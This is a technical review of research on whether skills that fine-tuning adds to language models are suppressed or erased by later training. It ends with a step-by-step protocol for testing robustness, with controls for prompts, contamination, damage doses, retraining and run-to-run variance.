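
To test whether the old ability remained, they deleted the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. In models fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the new ability. Deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a model to count, so the old ability must have survived fine-tuning.

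They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an answer from a model's internal vectors. In most cases a probe could still recover the number of *a*'s. Probes did worse when they had used a larger learning rate and the model had little pre-training on counting *b*.

Finally, they trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. To check that fast relearning didn't just mean the task was easy, they also trained a control model that had never learned to count *a*. The control needed about 4,500 steps to count perfectly. The fine-tuned models needed between 100 and 1,000 steps if they had often practised counting *b* in pre-training, and about 3,000 if they had not.

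Jain and colleagues repeated the test with small language models that write short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control pre-trained without twists each included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

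Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, found a similar result in Llama 2 7B after training it on random answers to multiple-choice questions. Linear probes could still identify the right answers about as well as before the training, even on tasks where the model was now guessing.

In these experiments, the older ability survived and the behaviour added on top of it was easy to remove. If instruction fine-tuning also mainly adds a wrapper around the base model's abilities, later training could remove the wrapper and leave those abilities intact. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training this way. But the results may not apply to more complex skills, because counting letters is much simpler than solving mathematics problems. A larger learning rate also sometimes changed the underlying ability.

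### Three ways to train on the same kind of solutions

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, studied whether repeating training examples makes a much larger model's reasoning more fragile under later training. Such repetition is common when teaching reasoning with little data. The s1 recipe makes 5 passes over its thousand worked solutions, and LIMO, a similar recipe, makes 15 passes over its own. In tests right after training, this repetition looks harmless or even helpful.

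Sheikh's experiments used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of 221 MATH-500 problems when each response began with an open reasoning block. Sheikh trained the model on its own correct solutions to other problems. These solutions contained little mathematics that was new to it, so any difference between the resulting models should come from how Sheikh presented the solutions during training.

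| Model | Problems | Solutions per problem | Average times it saw each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | up to 8 | about 1 |

Each of the three models received 140 updates of 32 examples through LoRA. Sheikh then trained them and the base model on material that did not teach them to solve mathematics problems. The mildest stage was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses, at the same learning rate as the reasoning training. Two harsher stages lasted only 20 updates but used three times that learning rate. One used some of the same instructions, and the other used short puzzles with bare answers, which rewarded the model for answering without reasoning.

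| Model | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Sheikh's main measure is the drilled model's extra loss, or how many more points it lost than a comparison model. In the harsh instruction stage, the drilled model lost 36.1 points and the once-trained model gained 0.1, so the extra loss was 36.2 points.

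The drilled model was trained on each text many times, but also on far fewer problems than the once-trained model, and either difference could have made it fragile. The fresh-solution model was trained on the drilled model's problems in the same order and just as often, but with a different solution each time. If having few problems caused the damage, this model should have failed too. It stayed within a point of the once-trained model in all three stages, so the cause must be the repetition of the same texts.

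A little repetition did no such harm to this model. When drilled for 3.3 passes over the solutions, it still scored 94.0% and 92.8% after the two harsh stages. The learning rate in later training also mattered a great deal. The drilled model lost 13.1 extra points after 60 updates on instructions at the original rate, but 36.2 after 20 updates at three times that rate, although the number of updates multiplied by the rate was the same.

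The damage was worse when Sheikh replaced the model's own solutions with ones from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model. After the two harsh stages, the drilled model scored 33.7% and 1.1%, while a model that saw a fresh solution at each visit scored 95.4% after each. Using a stronger model's solutions is closer to what s1 and LIMO do, but the training moved the 9B model only slightly towards its teacher's writing style. The experiment is therefore a better test of repeating a teacher's texts than of those recipes as a whole.

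### How quickly the skill came back

After the bare-answer stage, the drilled model's typical response had shrunk to 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. It usually stopped partway through its reasoning, and 40% of its responses contained no marked final answer. Counting correct answers that lacked the expected marking raised its score by only 9.7 points, so answer format explains little of the loss.

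Sheikh tried to keep the model going by adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early. This removed 41% of the extra loss after the harsh instruction stage and 6.5% after the bare-answer stage. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, a recovery this small meant the model had truly lost the skill.

Retraining led to the opposite conclusion. Sheikh trained the damaged models on correct solutions to problems that none of them had seen, and measured the share of the gap that *k* updates closed:

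$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}$$

Here *a*₀ is the damaged model's accuracy, *a*ₖ is its accuracy after *k* updates, and *a*_ref is the accuracy of the once-trained model after the same later stage. A single update raised the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%, so

$$R_1 = \frac{84.7 - 59.3}{94.7 - 59.3} = \frac{25.4}{35.4} \approx 0.72$$

After five updates (160 examples), it scored 93.9% and *R*₅ was 0.98. The model that had fallen to 22.5% reached 92.8%, and the one that had fallen to 1.1% reached 91.5%. The same retraining changed the once-trained model's score by at most 0.6 points, so retraining on the solutions repaired the damage rather than raising scores in general.

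Five updates might still have taught some mathematics, so Sheikh retrained two of the damaged models on the base model's responses to chat prompts. These responses show how to open a reasoning block, reason and then answer, but only about 1% of the prompts were mathematics word problems. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap in one model and 97% in the other. The models had kept their mathematical ability and needed only to relearn how to reason at length.

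This is strong evidence of suppression, but the set-up made complete erasure impossible because removing the LoRA weights would have restored a base model that solves 94.7% of the problems. Sheikh acknowledges that some recovery was possible in principle and that training all the weights might make relearning slower.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a gain from fine-tuning lasts, because the three models scored about the same as the base model before the later training. A gain does appear when the models answer freely, without a reasoning block opened for them: the base model scored 74.7%, the once-trained model 94.1% and the drilled model 95.2%. Reasoning training had apparently made the trained models reason more consistently. After the harsh instruction stage, none of these models opened a reasoning block by itself, and all scored between 22.4% and 33.5%. Since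 those scores differ by at most about 11 points, no more than that much of the roughly 20-point gain can have survived, even in the once-trained model, whose mathematical ability was intact.

### Why repetition might make a skill fragile

Repetition had changed the drilled model before any later training, although its accuracy gave no sign of this. Sheikh measured how much less likely the base model's own solutions had become under a trained model θ:

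$$B(\theta) = \text{average over tokens of } \big[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \log p_{\theta}(y_t)\big]$$

*B* was 0.111 for the drilled model, meaning each token had become about 10% less likely on average. For the once-trained model it was 0.0004. Most of the difference came from places where both the drilled model and the base model had the same most likely token, but the drilled model gave it a higher probability. Sheikh calls this over-sharpening.

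To test whether over-sharpening alone causes the damage, Sheikh trained another model on solutions that the base model had written at a lower temperature, which made them less varied. This model reached a *B* of 0.082 without seeing texts repeatedly, yet its loss in both harsh stages was within two points of the once-trained model's. Repetition must therefore do more than over-sharpen the model, unless the damage begins only at a *B* between 0.082 and 0.111. Another explanation, which Sheikh mentions but did not test, is that repetition leaves the added weights in a state where any later update does more harm.

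Ji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned behaviour is easy to lose because pre-training used vastly more data than fine-tuning, so further training tends to pull a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour. This fits the wrapper picture but does not explain the drilled model's failure, since a return to the base model's behaviour would have left it solving about 95% of the problems. The harsh instruction stage did make the base model's solutions slightly more likely again, but it reversed only about 0.006 of the 0.111 change while accuracy collapsed.

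Two remedies worked, although the damage is not fully explained. The first, using a different solution each time a problem is repeated, prevented the damage in every mathematics experiment where Sheikh tried it, but it needs up to eight correct solutions per problem. The second, replay, mixes earlier training examples into the later training. When two of the 32 examples in each batch came from the original solutions, the extra loss after 60 updates at the original learning rate fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sheikh did not test replay in the harsh stages, and it requires the original training data, which someone who downloads a model often doesn't have.

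### Variation between runs and failed predictions

Repetition was harmful in every mathematics run, but the size of the harm varied widely. With four different sets of solutions, the extra loss in the harsh instruction stage was 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points. The set with the smallest extra loss in that stage had one of the largest in the bare-answer stage, at 88.6 points. The extra loss varied less with 60 updates at the original learning rate, ranging from 13.1 to 17.8 points over three runs. A single run can therefore show that repetition is harmful, but it can't be used to predict the size of the harm in another run.

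Two other models also became fragile. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the harsh instruction stage lowered the drilled version to 22.3% and the once-trained version to 81.4%. In a larger Qwen model, with 35 billion weights, the drilled version scored 50.8% and the once-trained version 91.0%. But the untrained 35B base model fell to 48.1% in the same stage, so an inherited skill can be fragile in that model without any repetition. The comparison is imperfect because the base model started the stage with newly added weights, while the other two versions kept theirs.

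Sheikh recorded 70 predictions before running the experiments. Fifty held, 17 failed at least in part, and 3 could not be judged. Twelve of the failures concerned an early set of arithmetic experiments. In one of the others, Sheikh predicted that the model drilled on gpt-oss-120b's solutions would lose at least 10 extra points after 60 gentler updates, but it lost 6.9. Sheikh also expected the later stage to push the drilled model further from the base model's solutions than the other models, but the drilled model moved slightly closer.

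The "Wait" experiment met the criterion for a lost skill, but the retraining experiment then showed that the skill was not lost. Registering a prediction prevents a researcher from moving the threshold afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold measures the right thing. The predictions that held may have the same problem.

### A skill the base model could not perform

Sheikh also taught the base model to multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it could hardly do before. The base model could already solve most of a small sample when allowed four times as many tokens, so the training taught it a shorter procedure rather than multiplication itself.

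| Model | After learning the skill | After 60 gentler updates | After the harsh instruction stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 0.1% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 0.4% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 0.4% |

Repetition mainly made the skill harder to learn. Assuming the base model would have stayed near zero, the retained gain after the gentler updates was about 0.70 for the drilled model, 0.77 for the once-trained model and 0.67 for the fresh-solution model, so fresh solutions gave no protection here.

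The harsh stage destroyed nearly the whole gain, regardless of how the model had learned the skill. The same stage did not affect the once-trained model's competition mathematics, so in this case an added procedure was far more fragile than an inherited ability. However, this was only one artificial task, and correct but longer solutions may have been scored as failures because of the strict token limit. Sheikh did not retrain these models afterwards, so we don't know whether the harsh stage suppressed the new procedure or erased it. That comparison would be the most informative about skills that fine-tuning adds.

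### Better answers without reasoning

A model can also stop writing out its reasoning even as its scores improve. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions. The training responses included explanations but no separate reasoning block, as is common in datasets for adapting models. During training, they tracked how often each model still produced a complete, non-empty reasoning block before its answer.

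In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid reasoning on chemistry questions fell to zero, while the share of correct answers rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed the decline in reasoning.

The loss could spread to subjects outside the training data. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B ended with valid reasoning in 60% of its responses and correct answers in 80%. Of the responses with valid reasoning, 98% were correct. These contributed about 59 of the 80 points, so the remaining 40% of responses must have been right only a little more than half the time:

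$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60 \times 0.98}{0.40} \approx 0.53$$

This suggests that the model could still reason well but did so less often. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the problems on which it still reasoned may have been easier. Twist and colleagues also caution that a valid block may contain incorrect reasoning or have no influence on the answer.

The effect of later training could depend on whether the developer puts an empty reasoning block before each training answer. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, leaving the block out reduced valid reasoning on chemistry to zero, while including it preserved 71%. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the block, so neither choice is safe for every model.

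Loss masking can reduce the problem. Ordinary training includes the markers of an empty reasoning block in the loss, which teaches the model to leave the block empty. Masking drops those tokens from the loss, so the model learns the answer without being trained to skip the reasoning. With masking, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept a high rate of valid reasoning on GSM8K, and kept much more of it on chemistry than they did after ordinary training. But Qwen3-8B's best chemistry score was lower with masking (44% to 47%) than when it trained on reasoning written by a stronger model (55%).

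Olmo-3-7B was an exception. It usually began its reasoning but failed to complete it properly, and masking only partly helped. Training it on another model's reasoning made the problem worse, and 22% of its GSM8K responses then contained valid reasoning. Including reasoning in the training data is evidently not enough to preserve it.

### Learning another model's style

Fine-tuning a model on text from a different model (off-model fine-tuning) can damage its reasoning, even when the text is unrelated to the tests. When researchers trained several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts, some of the trained models became much worse at competition mathematics but mostly kept their MMLU and IFEval scores. Performance fell most on the harder problems, which need longer reasoning.

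Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from stronger models, so imitation of weaker teachers can't be the whole explanation. When a label in the prompt marked which training examples came from the other model, the student did badly with that label and normally with a different one, so the training had not simply scrambled the weights.

The experimenters tentatively suggest that the student takes on an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons poorly in it. A Qwen model trained on a small Llama model's answers stopped laying out its mathematics in its usual way. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before the change usually restored most of its mathematics scores. Starting its response with a few lines of text it had produced before the change also helped. Training on lists of numbers from another model did much less harm, as one would expect if prose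 style were the problem.

Each piece of evidence is weak alone, but together they fit Sheikh's finding that training on the form of reasoning can restore mathematical ability. They also extend it beyond LoRA, since Qwen models recovered in the same way after training that changed all their weights. A 70B Llama model recovered less completely. Repeated sampling narrowed but did not close the gap between the damaged and original models, so the change in style may not account for the whole loss.

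### Losses that an average can hide

If a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, its average score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models question by question, before and after a stage of training. It counted answers that changed from right to wrong as forgetting and those that changed from wrong to right as backward transfer. The study covered nearly 30 such pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions.

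On multiple-choice tests, some answers change because of lucky guesses. For questions with *k* options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that guessing turns from right to wrong as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where *a*_pre and *a*_post are the accuracies before and after training. They subtract this from the observed forgetting.

The formula can subtract too little, because a model is likely to guess on many of the same questions both times. Suppose a model knows 73.3% of the answers on a four-option test, guesses the rest, and scores 80%. If it takes the test twice and guesses afresh each time, 5% of its answers (26.7% × ¼ × ¾) will change from right to wrong although it has forgotten nothing. The formula subtracts only 1.3%. Harmon and colleagues class forgetting below 10% as low, so guessing could account for a good part of the forgetting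 in that range.

With that reservation, they found low to moderate forgetting after instruction fine-tuning, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Mathematics improved considerably. Reasoning training from a base model brought even larger gains in mathematics and logic, with similar forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less after instruction fine-tuning. This is less forgetting than many earlier studies of sequential training would suggest, perhaps because developers' training pipelines differ from the set-ups in those studies.

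In models that had already been instruction fine-tuned, a small amount of further reasoning training changed few answers in either direction. Larger amounts had mixed effects that no single factor explained. Averaging the weights of models from different training stages did not reliably prevent forgetting.

A model that changes an answer from right to wrong after training may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples and instruct models none, so some of the changed answers may come from the difference in prompts. They also traced most of the heavy forgetting in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to its failure to follow the prompt, which sometimes led it to produce random text in several languages. They did not retrain the models to see which correct answers came back.

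## How to test whether a fine-tuned skill is robust

The results of many experiments on fine-tuned skills have more than one possible explanation because the experiments lack a control, such as a pruned base model, milder damage or some retraining. Most of these controls already appear in published work. The procedure below combines them, using a base model, the instruct model made from it, and a test that a program can mark.

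| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Give the base model its best prompt | Treating a bad prompt as a missing skill |
| Give both models the same small amount of task training | Treating familiarity with the task format as a gain |
| Use new problems on which both models score well above the floor | Rewarding memorized answers, or missing a loss because the score can't fall |
| Apply several doses of damage, and compare them with random damage | Drawing a conclusion from a dose that was too weak or too strong |
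| Match the general damage to the two models | Mistaking a general breakdown for the loss of one skill |
| Score written answers as well as multiple choice | Mistaking a change in how a model answers for a change in what it can do |
| Test with and without making the model reason | Mistaking a lost habit for a lost ability |
| Retrain the damaged model and the base model on the same material | Calling a suppressed skill erased, or an easily learned skill suppressed |
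| Repeat the training run | Mistaking one lucky or unlucky run for a general effect |

### A fair starting score for the base model

The gain from training looks larger if the base model is tested with an unsuitable prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template. The base models scored much lower with the template. Reinforcement learning then seemed to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal, but most of the improvement only brought it back to the untrained model's score without the template.

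A fairer comparison would use the same number of prompts for each model, with and without worked examples and the chat template. The experimenter should choose each model's best prompt on a separate set of problems, because choosing it on the test itself would favour prompts that happened to suit those questions. Both models should also get the same number of attempts and use the same sampling method. Munjal and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the sampling method.

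### Training both models before testing them

Even the best prompt may not make up for one model having had less practice at the test task than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of a test without including its questions, such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training. They don't regard this as cheating, but it gives some models an advantage over others.

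They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its training budget, they fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *r* is the guessing rate, and *c*_e marks the amount of computation below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The last term is noise.

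The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same fine-tuning, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Some older models that had scored no better than chance gained ten points or more.

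They also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning one copy of each of the larger old models. The tuned copies led the untuned ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they trained both groups further on the same data, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

The method also worked on 36 instruct and chat models, where it cut newer models' lead over older ones on GSM8K from 15.4 points to 2.7. This doesn't show how much of an instruct model's lead over its own base model would remain, because the comparison didn't include base models.

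Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 base and instruct models with up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned every model separately for each of 24 tests, which produced 1,464 models, and asked whether different tests ranked the models in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

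With the extra training, average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two tests agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%. For the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Some base models and their instruct versions also ranked closer together after the extra training. In one ranking on a question-answering test, Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version came first and 17th before the training, and first and second after it. Qwen2.5-14B and its instruct version went from second and 24th to third and fourth. The instruct versions had apparently kept most of the ability the test measured but were answering in a way that lost points.

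However, 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as a format. Training a base model on that many is a form of instruction fine-tuning, and might recreate the gain that the experiment should measure. A smaller training set would separate the two effects better. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling, so 100 examples would be a reasonable starting point. Another option would be Sheikh's chat responses, which show a model how to reason at length but contain almost no mathematics.

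In this invented example, each row gives the two models a fairer comparison than the one above it:

| Condition | Base | Instruct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35% | 80% | 45 |
| Best prompt for each model | 55% | 81% | 26 |
| Best prompt and 100 training examples | 64% | 82% | 18 |

Prompting and a little practice account for 27 of the 45 points. The other 18 might be a new skill, so it makes sense to measure their robustness separately. An experimenter who damages only the first pair of models could conclude that the gain is fragile when only the answer format is fragile.

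### Problems that neither model has seen

A model may do well on a test because its pre-training data contained the test questions. This is called contamination. Wu and colleagues checked for it by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 newer problems, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none and answered 2% correctly.

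Nepal and colleagues also tested the general model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and it reconstructed the missing text of 21.2% of the problems. Many of the problems were almost certainly in its training data. These completions are weaker evidence that either Qwen model had memorized the answers, because a model that can reconstruct the missing text can then solve the problem in the ordinary way.

Contamination doesn't cancel out when we subtract the base score from the instruct score. Both models share their pre-training, but fine-tuning may make memorized solutions easier to elicit. The gain would then appear on the old test but not on new problems.

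Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with random rewards, where each answer had a 50% chance of being counted as correct, whether or not it was right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. They then generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and trained on those with five or ten operations. On these problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had helped it retrieve memorized answers on MATH-500.

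That may be right, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. Long sums with decimal answers need different skills from competition mathematics, and the researchers gave partial credit for answers that came close. New competition problems would make a better comparison, but there are few of them (AIME, for instance, has only 30 a year). Whatever the explanation, training with random rewards is a useful control, because if a meaningless signal produces the same gain as a meaningful one, the gain can't come from what the signal was supposed to teach.

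Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test questions, from benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH-500, for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But a check of fine-tuning data would miss questions that entered during pre-training. Outsiders usually can't check either stage. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models come with no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it directly without the training data.

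Using new questions also doesn't remove the advantage of practice on similar tasks. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, restricts access to its questions to keep them out of training data. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, newer models still scored 1.4 points higher on it than older ones, and training all the models on multiple-choice questions reduced the lead to 0.2. So a test needs to use new problems and give all the models similar practice beforehand.

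The matched practice has to resemble the test. Most of the training questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten, and the same training removed only a third of the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, training removed about two thirds.

### Several doses, with random damage for comparison

Both models must score well above the floor before the damage and still be above it afterward. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the guessing rate. On a test like IFEval, where even damaged models that write nonsense earn points, one can estimate the floor by grading a model's answers against the wrong prompts. Scores must also be low enough at the start for a gain to show. Sheikh's base model already solved 94.7% of the mathematics problems, so further training could hardly produce a measurable gain.

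A single dose of damage can give almost any result, as in this invented example:

| Neurons removed | Base | Instruct | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 48% | 77% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 42% | 66% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 0.37 |
| 40% | 3% | 3% | 0.00 |

Up to the 20% dose, both models in the table keep nearly the same share of their original scores, so there is no sign that the fine-tuned part is weaker than the rest. Testing only one dose would have been misleading, because the gain looks robust at 5% and seems to have vanished at 40%.

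To test whether a skill depends on particular neurons or layers, the experimenter should compare removing them with removing the same number at random. If both reduce the gain equally, the result shows only that the network needs most of its parts. The experimenter should try several random selections and report each result separately, because one selection may happen to include a vital layer. In Borobia and colleagues' experiment with random layers, one of five trials accounted for nearly the whole average.

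The same dose may also do more general harm to one model than to the other. Suppose removing 10% of the neurons doubles the base model's perplexity on ordinary text and triples the instruct model's. The instruct model might fail at mathematics because it has trouble writing at all. Removing fewer of its neurons, so that its perplexity also doubles, would show whether mathematics suffers more than other abilities. Scores at equal doses are still useful to a developer who wants to compress the model and cares more about whether it fails than why.

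Perplexity is only a rough guide to general damage. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' perplexity on new text predicted quite well how they would rank on other tests after task training (τ = 0.78), but instruct models' perplexity was a much weaker predictor (τ = 0.51). Instruction fine-tuning tends to raise perplexity on general text while improving test scores, so it makes more sense to compare each damaged model with its own intact version than to match the base and instruct models on absolute perplexity.

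### Written answers and lettered options

Damage to layers often looks milder on multiple-choice tests than on tests that require written answers. The test format can also create a gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored ARC, a set of school science questions, by the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, and newer models had no clear lead. When the models had to pick a lettered option instead, newer models led by 12 points. On MMLU, the lead was about 7 points with lettered options and less than one point with full-text scoring.

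A higher score on multiple-choice questions can mean that a model has become better at choosing letters, without knowing more. Written answers avoid this problem, but a grading program may reject a correct one because of its layout. If the two formats disagree, reading a sample of the written answers should show whether the model got the content or the format wrong. Running two grading programs is another easy check. In Munjal and colleagues' results, Llama3-70B gained 7.2 points on MATH-500 with one program and 3.6 with the other.

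### Telling a lost habit from a lost ability

A reasoning model may fail because it no longer reasons before it answers. To check this, an experimenter can begin the response with an open reasoning block, so the model has to continue from there. Sheikh calls the model's score with this opening "forced accuracy" and its score without it "free accuracy".

Free and forced accuracy can lead to very different conclusions. After the harsh round of instruction training, the drilled model trailed the once-trained model by 9.7 points in free accuracy but by 35.4 points in forced accuracy. The once-trained model could still reason well, but only its forced accuracy showed this.

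A report should include both free and forced accuracy, because free accuracy measures what the model will do in practice. Forced accuracy can still underestimate ability, because a model may start its reasoning and then abandon it after a few lines, in which case retraining is a better test.

### Relearning compared with learning

Fast recovery suggests that a skill survived, but only if the skill takes longer to learn from scratch. The base model can serve as the control. Suppose the damaged instruct model needs *n*_relearn updates to reach a target score and the base model needs *n*_learn updates on the same material. The saving is

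$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{relearn}}}{n_{\text{learn}}}$$

A savings value near 1 suggests that the skill was suppressed. A value near 0 means that the earlier fine-tuning left nothing that speeds up learning, so the skill was effectively erased. In Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiment, savings ranged from 0.33 to 0.98, which shows that suppression and erasure are the ends of a scale.

If the damage removed layers or neurons, the base model should lose the same parts before training. Otherwise the damaged instruct model might relearn slowly just because its network is smaller. The intact instruct model should also be retrained, in case the retraining data itself raises or lowers scores. The retraining problems must be different from the test problems, or the model could recover by memorizing answers.

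### Sampling error and variation between runs

Test scores are uncertain because a test contains only some of the problems one could ask. Sheikh used 221 problems, and most of the models solved about 95% of them before the later training. If a model answers each problem once, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{221}} \approx 0.015$$

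or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so the true score probably lies between 92% and 98%. Sheikh sampled four answers per problem. If the four were independent, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points. If the model always succeeded or always failed on a given problem, the extra answers would add no information and it would stay at 1.5. The real value lies somewhere in between.

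Small tests are much less precise than large ones. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by over 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results from running nine models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the random sampling. The standard deviation of the scores across runs was between 5 and 15 points.

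The retained gain is less certain than any single score because it combines four of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, all four scores are near 50%, and their errors are independent. Each score then has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the gain falls from 10 points to 5, the retained gain is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1, which includes both losing the whole gain and keeping all of it. If the gain falls from 40 points to 20, the interval is about 0.38 to 0.62. Giving all the models the same problems usually narrows these intervals, because a hard problem lowers every model's score.

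None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. In Sheikh's four runs of the harsh instruction stage, the drilled model's extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, with an average of 39.7 and a standard deviation of 20.7. That standard deviation is many times the sampling error of 1.5 points. Sampling error is largest in the middle of the scale, and even there it would be only 3.4 points for a single score on this test.

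With *m* training runs and *n* test problems, the uncertainty of an average result is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{n}$$

where the two σ are the spread between runs and between problems. Adding test problems reduces only the second term. With a single run, the uncertainty can't fall below 20.7 points here, even with a million problems. Four runs give a 95% interval of about 7 to 73 points, which is enough to say that the repetition was harmful but says little about how harmful it was.

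Scores can vary widely even when only the random seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three such runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in Greek. They scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any change to the data or training method had produced. The lowest-scoring run left out the required answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Some of the variation may therefore come from how the model presents its answers, which the tests for format and habit would help reveal.

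*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends that researchers check that an improvement exceeds the spread between identical runs before calling one training method better than another. Repeating runs need not be expensive, since all the runs Sheikh reports together cost about $2,437 in computing time at list prices.

Researchers who test released models can't repeat the developer's training. Meta published one Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so Martra's results describe a single training run, no matter how precise the scores are. Testing several model families helps, because a pattern that recurs in models from different developers is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the families also differ in data and method, so researchers can't tell from the comparison which of these causes a difference between them.

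### From open models to larger closed ones

Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 70 billion weights and are free to download. Experiments on them can show that an effect is possible, such as a model losing nearly all of its mathematics score and recovering it after a few updates. They can also show which controls matter. But the size of an effect in a small open model is a poor guide to its size in a larger closed one.

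The gain from instruction fine-tuning seems to shrink as models grow. In Munjal and colleagues' MATH-500 results, it was 14.2 points for the 3-billion-weight SmolLM-3B and 0.4 for the trillion-weight Kimi-K2. But the base version of Kimi-K2 already scored 93.8%, which left little room for improvement, so a harder test might show a larger gain. The two models also come from different developers.

Models of different sizes in the same family can differ in fragility. Sheikh's harsh round of instruction training left the 9-billion-weight Qwen base model unharmed but halved the accuracy of the 35-billion-weight one. The larger model also has a different design, in which only about 3 billion weights are active for each token, so size may not be the cause. Applying one training method to several sizes of the same design would give a more reliable trend, but using that trend to predict the result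 for a model many times larger would still be a guess.

Outsiders testing a closed model can usually change the prompt and sample many answers, but they can't remove layers, and without access to the base version they can't calculate a gain. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning either, which rules out matched training and retraining. The developers have the base model, the training data and the means to retrain, so they could carry out every step themselves or give outside evaluators the access to do it.
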